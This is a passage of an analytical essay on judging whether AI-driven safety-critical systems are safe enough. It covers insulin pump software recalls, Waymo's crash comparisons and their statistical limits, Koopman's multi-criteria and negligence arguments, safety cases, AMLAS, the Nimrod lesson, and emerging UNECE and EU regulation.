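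The same review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or stated how much performance would have to fall before the manufacturer retrained the model. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's accident database doesn't fill this gap. A hospital may therefore have to detect the decline on its own.

One company has updated Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, under a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets on patients whose data had not been used in training. A test like this on stored data would not be enough for a device that acts on the body. The Omnipod 6 dosing algorithm has no change control plan, according to its clearance record from the FDA (2026), and the agency cleared it in eight weeks. If reviews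 are that quick, a manufacturer may see little reason to write a plan.

Plans could still suit narrow changes to insulin systems, such as support for a new sensor, if the protocol includes tests on simulated patients, on real hardware and, where necessary, on people. Even these changes need care, because the recall of 122,958 Tandem pumps involved one particular sensor model, and so did a 2026 recall of the iLet. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), two software versions could react to a delayed reading by switching to a mode that corrected high or low glucose only if the user entered a measurement. The FDA gave the cause as "software change control".

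### Patients and road users

Developers of medical devices have some advantages over carmakers. They know who will use an insulin pump, and a doctor can check whether it suits that person. Patients can agree to take part in a randomised trial, but nobody asks cyclists near a robotaxi for their consent. Every pump manufacturer can also use the same measure of near misses, glucose readings below 54 mg/dL, and a few hundred users can provide useful data on it within weeks. Deaths are too rare for most trials to measure, as they are on the road.

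A surgical robot treats one patient at a time, with a surgeon in the room who can take over. But a dosing fault can affect thousands of insulin pump users on the same night, while they and their doctors are asleep. An insulin error usually takes longer to cause harm than a steering error, which leaves time for an alarm to wake someone, if the alarm works.

The safe state is the hardest thing to carry over. Stopping insulin is right when glucose is low and falling, but if the pump stays off, the user can develop ketoacidosis. Continuing at the usual rate avoids that but can be dangerous after exercise or a missed meal. According to Innolitics, when the iLet loses its sensor, it temporarily gives background insulin based on the user's past needs and accepts fingerstick measurements. When Tandem found the fault in how its software filled gaps in sensor data, it told users to switch off automatic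 adjustment and let the pump continue at their programmed rates.

A safety check can cause harm if it assumes that stopping is safe. Tandem's Mobi insulin pump has a motor that vibrates to alert the user. According to a recall notice reproduced by ItsRecalled, a software fault could wrongly report this motor as broken and stop all insulin delivery. The recall covered 17,745 pumps, according to RegDataLab. Even if the motor had failed, the pump could have sounded an alarm and kept delivering insulin while the user arranged a replacement.

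## Is it enough to be safer than people on average?

Regulators allow insulin pumps that sometimes injure people, because patients do better with them overall. Supporters of robotaxis make a similar argument. If a fleet injures people at a rate of $r_a$ per mile and human drivers do so at a higher rate of $r_h$, a fleet that takes over $M$ miles of human driving prevents, on average,

$$M\,(r_h-r_a)$$

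injuries. On this view, keeping such a fleet off the road costs lives.

The formula assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. A journey nobody would otherwise have made adds $r_a$ injuries per mile and prevents none. But if the fleet's injury rate is 18 percent of the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 4.6 extra miles for every mile it replaced before the benefit disappeared. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the fleet's rate is that low.

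### What Waymo's figures show

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind. The September 2026 version covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below follow from its published percentages and differences.

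| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This matters because the human rate of serious crashes is almost four times as high in its San Francisco benchmark as in its Phoenix one. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles count towards the human figures, but when a robotaxi collides with a human driver, only the robotaxi counts towards the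 fleet's. Counting each human crash only once would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for reported injuries to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so they probably understate its advantage slightly.

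Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If the human rate is exact, a 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction lies between about 85 and 99 percent. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time. Each additional serious crash would lower the reduction by 1.7 points, so five more would still leave it at 86 percent.

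The benefit also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions fell by 96 percent, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48 percent. The figures pool every software version Waymo has used, so they describe the fleet's past driving better than they predict the next version's.

### Independent checks and the question of deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked the comparison by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. Only 22 percent would or might have been reported. In 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had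 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent than with human drivers.

The judgements were subjective, and Waymo supplied the mileage because there is no national requirement to report it. But the method makes no assumption about how many crashes people fail to report, and its result still agrees with Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types. It can't measure a crash rate, but the pattern of crashes points in the same direction.

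Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, which accounts for part of the reduction in injuries. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy in them too, and Waymo's own airbags deployed 95 percent less often than the benchmark rate.

Newer cars also crash less than older ones. Automatic emergency braking can make a car safer and so hide the danger added by its computer driver. Koopman, the safety engineer who wrote *Embodied AI Safety*, calls this a "risk subsidy." In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) cite data on a driver-assistance feature. Early users' cars crashed 11 percent more often with it on than off, but still less often than the average American car. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven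 cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

None of this shows how often the cars are involved in deaths. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, the expected number over 50 million miles is 1.1, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as people would have a one in three chance of having none. The fact that the IIHS found none is therefore weak evidence that the cars are safer. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is six, and a fleet as dangerous as people would still have about a 6 percent chance of having two or fewer.

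A robotaxi can be involved in a fatal crash without contributing to the death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stationary cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. A count of fatal crashes involving robotaxis includes this one, although a human driver in the Waymo's place could hardly have prevented it.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make, but the test can't show whether it would make fatal mistakes that people wouldn't.

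### Where the remaining harm falls

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that a fleet should harm no more people than human drivers do, but he considers this only a starting point. He imagines that self-driving cars replace all others in the United States and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, killed by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He expects the public to reject such cars despite the 30,000 lives saved.

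He is probably right about the public, but anger doesn't show that deploying the cars was wrong, since going back to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. A better objection is that comparing the cars with human drivers leaves out the option of fixing the cars. If all the deaths have the same identifiable cause, the manufacturers can make the cars slow down near schools and save most of the children too. So good crash figures don't excuse a known fault such as driving past stopped school buses.

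Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents that share a feature. They may involve the same traffic rule, group of people or design weakness, and they needn't have injured anyone yet. For example, robotaxis that stop in front of fire engines can delay a rescue without touching another vehicle, so crash statistics would not include the person waiting to be rescued.

Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which kill three times as many pedestrians as cars do now. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so the new total would be about 22,600 deaths, far below the current total of about 40,000. Passengers would be safer, but pedestrians would be in more danger, including many who couldn't afford a ride. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles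 recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total deaths fall.

Waymo's figures are evidence against such a transfer of risk to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists in general, but they don't separate out children, wheelchair users or road workers. The IIHS study shows how long an answer can take. It included three crashes with cyclists, which was 1.19 times the human rate. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been far below the human rate or more than three times it. Waymo's later figures settle the question for cyclists, at least for injuries, but this took over five times the mileage, and smaller groups will take longer.

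Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If analysts test 20 groups whose risk hasn't changed, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Crash counts alone therefore aren't enough to show whether a particular group's risk has changed. A company can test directly whether its cars recognise wheelchair users as early as other pedestrians, without waiting for injury data to accumulate.

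### A duty of care in each encounter

Negligence law gives another reason to look beyond totals. Koopman and the law professor Widen describe a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps. An American court would normally find a human driver negligent for breaking the traffic law without an excuse. A spotless record might reduce the sentence but wouldn't change the verdict. Koopman and Widen want courts to apply the same standard to the computer driver and hold the manufacturer responsible.

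At present, an injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective, which requires expensive experts. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an Embedded podcast episode about his 2025 book, Koopman estimates that such a lawsuit makes financial sense only if the loss exceeds roughly one to ten million dollars. With a negligence claim, the injured person would need to prove only that the car drove carelessly.

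He proposes judging the car in each case against a competent and careful human driver. Robotaxis have stopped in the driveways of fire stations after detecting a fault. If the axle had broken, nobody could have done better. But in most cases a careful driver would have rolled another 20 feet to clear the exit, so the robotaxi should have done the same.

The standard also applies when somebody else is mostly to blame. Koopman and Widen discuss a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car because its software predicted that the car would turn off, as the road markings required. The car went straight instead, the robotaxi stopped in front of it, and the collision injured several people. The other driver broke two rules, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have waited. Koopman therefore wants companies to count all crashes, including those for which they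 bear little legal blame.

A good reply to part of this argument is that whether a company owes damages for one crash is a different question from whether its fleet should stay on the road. A surgeon with the best results in the country still has to compensate a patient she injures through carelessness, but her hospital wouldn't normally stop her from operating. Similarly, a robotaxi company can be liable for every negligent crash and still deserve its permit. Judging the machine only by the encounters it handled badly would also overlook the many in which it avoided a crash that a careful person would have had.

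The standard for revoking a person's driving licence is a poor way to judge a robotaxi fleet. A person with a dozen citations for passing school buses would lose her licence, but a fleet that covers 450,000 miles a day drives about as far as 12,000 Americans, among whom a dozen citations would be unremarkable. Unlike those drivers, though, robotaxis share their faults and corrections, so it makes more sense to measure how often the fault occurs per stopped bus and how long it continued after the company knew about it.

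### What waiting costs

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Groves, compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release prevented more deaths over the following decades in most scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, and waiting never had a clear advantage.

Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected in 271 million miles, or one fewer per 4.9 million miles. Withdrawing a fleet that drives 450,000 miles a day would therefore lead to about one more serious crash every 11 days, if people drove the same journeys themselves. Anyone who proposes to withdraw such a fleet over a fault that has hurt nobody should account for these extra crashes.

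The argument is weaker for a new company or a new version. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes billions of miles of driving to show that a fleet causes even 20 percent fewer deaths, so nobody could know before release whether a car was 10 percent safer or 10 percent more dangerous. If it is more dangerous, the people who die as a result have borne a risk for the sake of future road users, which Koopman and Widen regard as ethically controversial. A rushed release can also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes of Uber and Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged one in 2023.

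The argument that delay leads to deaths is also weak against a temporary restriction aimed at a known fault, as with the school buses, because the only lives at stake are those the lost journeys would have saved.

### Three tests for "safe enough"

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed that automated cars must cause less harm than human drivers, a test engineers call positive risk balance. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and American recalls are similar in that they begin with a specific defect. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer overall.

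The tests can give different answers about the same car.

| Car | Positive risk balance | Absence of unreasonable risk | Careful and competent driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes rarely but drives past stopped school buses | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Crashes more than people do, with no identifiable cause | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Crashes slightly less than the average driver, drunk drivers included | Passes | Probably passes | Probably fails |

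Koopman illustrates the second row with a city full of robotaxis that drive like 18-year-olds. They would miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions, but investigators might find no single defect that would justify a recall.

Which human drivers we use for comparison matters less for Waymo than for a car that is barely better than average. Even if careful drivers had serious crashes at only half the average rate, Waymo's three would still be 90 percent fewer than the 29 expected from careful drivers. But the careful-driver test also covers conduct, and a driver who regularly passes stopped school buses is not careful, even if they never crash.

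British safety law also requires companies to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. A company must therefore fix an avoidable fault if the repair is cheap, even if its system is already safer than people on average.

Koopman wants a car to pass several tests at once, including no worse harm than comparable human driving, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unresolved defects that would justify a recall, and no behaviour that would cost a person their licence. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", in which a design has to reach a threshold on every item and a better score on one can't make up for failing another. If the items were combined into a weighted total instead, a car that prevented enough crashes could pass no matter how many red lights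 it ignored.

This structure seems right for the main dangers, but each threshold needs its own evidence, and small groups produce little of it. One of his constraints, that robotaxis shouldn't draw people away from safer trains and buses, also depends on fares and timetables that a carmaker doesn't control, so it fits better in city transport policy.

Public expectations may be stricter than any of these tests. In survey research that Koopman and Widen cite, people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but only a hundredfold improvement was broadly acceptable. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 19 times lower than the human rate.

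### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case lets a company combine fleet statistics with reasoning about particular situations. It starts with a claim, gives an argument for why the claim should hold, and attaches evidence to each step. A good one also records the evidence against the claim. Here is an invented example for the fire stations:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A robotaxi that develops a fault doesn't block the exit of a fire station if it can still move. |
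| Argument | The map marks every exit. The car never plans a stop there, and after a fault it rolls clear before it stops. |
| Evidence | Staff checked the map against the city's list of stations. In 3,000 simulated faults, the car always cleared the exit. |
| Counter-evidence | Twice in the past year, a car that could still move stood on an exit for several minutes after losing its network connection. |

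By the rule of three, the simulations suggest that the car fails to clear the exit after fewer than one fault in 1,000. If the fleet has 50 faults a year at such exits, it should block an exit at most once every 20 years. Two cases in one year contradict this, so the simulations must have left something out. The engineers find that the car waits for a remote operator's permission to move, which never arrives without a network.

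A careful driver would have rolled forward without asking anyone. The company can let the car do the same at low speed when the way is clear, then simulate lost connections and repeat the tests. Or it can keep cars away from fire stations until it has a fix. It can't answer the two cases by citing its low crash rate, because that is evidence for a different claim.

Waymo makes a similar distinction. It uses its safety case and internal approval criteria to decide whether a version is safe enough, and treats its crash comparison as a check after release.

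### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance, its remote operators and the people around it. It lists topics the safety case must address and mistakes developers have made before, so an assessor can notice what is missing. An assessor can confirm that the case covers fire stations, for example, but still has to judge whether the argument about them is convincing. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular sensors.

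For the learned components, the University of York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It has six stages, illustrated here with a detector for fire engines:

1. Developers define what the car needs from the detector and where it will operate.
2. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as the distance at which it must recognise a fire engine.
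3. They show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. They justify their choice of model and how they trained it.
5. They verify the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. They test it in the car, with the real camera and computer, and plan how to handle its remaining errors.

Each stage comes with a template for its part of the argument. If the evidence doesn't support a claim, the developers go back to an earlier stage, as in the stop-sign example. AMLAS takes the requirements of the wider system as given, so even a perfect argument about the detector won't reveal a problem nobody has noticed, such as that a car might block a fire station.

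### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had missed the danger. He also found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the people preparing the case were documenting a conclusion they already believed. An independent adviser approved the work without examining it properly.

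Leveson, the developer of STPA, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Hundreds of millions of good miles could encourage this confirmation bias, just as 30 years of flying did. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

One remedy is to build this search into the safety case. For every claim, a separate team writes down what would make it false, such as "the simulator never loses its network connection". The developers must refute each of these doubts, which some researchers call "defeaters", with evidence, change the design, or leave the doubt open for the assessor to see. The company can also set thresholds before it sees the results, and reopen the case when data from the fleet contradict it. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the safety case a "risk case" to remind authors to look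 for risks.

These remedies are sensible, but there is little experimental evidence of how well they work. A team of critics will achieve little if its members lose their bonuses when a release is late.

### Who judges the case?

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though states such as California require permits for driverless operation. A manufacturer knows its software best but has the most to gain from releasing it. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor, who may work for the manufacturer if the developers have no control over the assessment. An outside firm is more independent, but the manufacturer usually chooses and pays it. A public authority has the clearest duty to people outside the car, but it may lack the staff to scrutinize thousands of pages of safety arguments.

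The Nimrod had all of these layers, so adding another sign-off is not enough. An assessor needs access to raw test results and incident recordings, and enough time to run some unannounced tests, and the authority needs the power to refuse approval.

Under the British act, the government authorises a vehicle, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. In Koopman and Widen's example, the police would therefore have no reason to arrest the sleeping owner for running the red light.

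International rules are moving in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft, as described in the same site's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, combined two of the three tests by requiring a car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

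Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and present a safety case supported by simulations, track tests and real driving. They must also monitor the cars after release and report what they find. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure that cars must reach. This avoids the weaknesses of an average, but authorities in different countries may accept very different arguments.

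The forum adopted two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is for countries where an authority approves vehicles, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan. The other is a global technical regulation for members of a second treaty, including the United States and China. A country that votes for the global regulation must consider adopting it into national law but doesn't have to adopt it. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

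Factory robots fall under the EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must take part in the assessment. That would cover a neural network that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person and continues to learn in the factory. It is debatable whether the rule also covers a network that stops learning before sale. A laser scanner with a fixed program does not need outside assessment if its manufacturer follows the official standards.

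The EU AI Act adds requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products that already need an outside assessment. In the version adopted in 2024, these include machinery and medical devices. Developers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The requirements for such products were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Cars are largely exempt because the act leaves the Commission to add similar requirements to the EU's vehicle rules.
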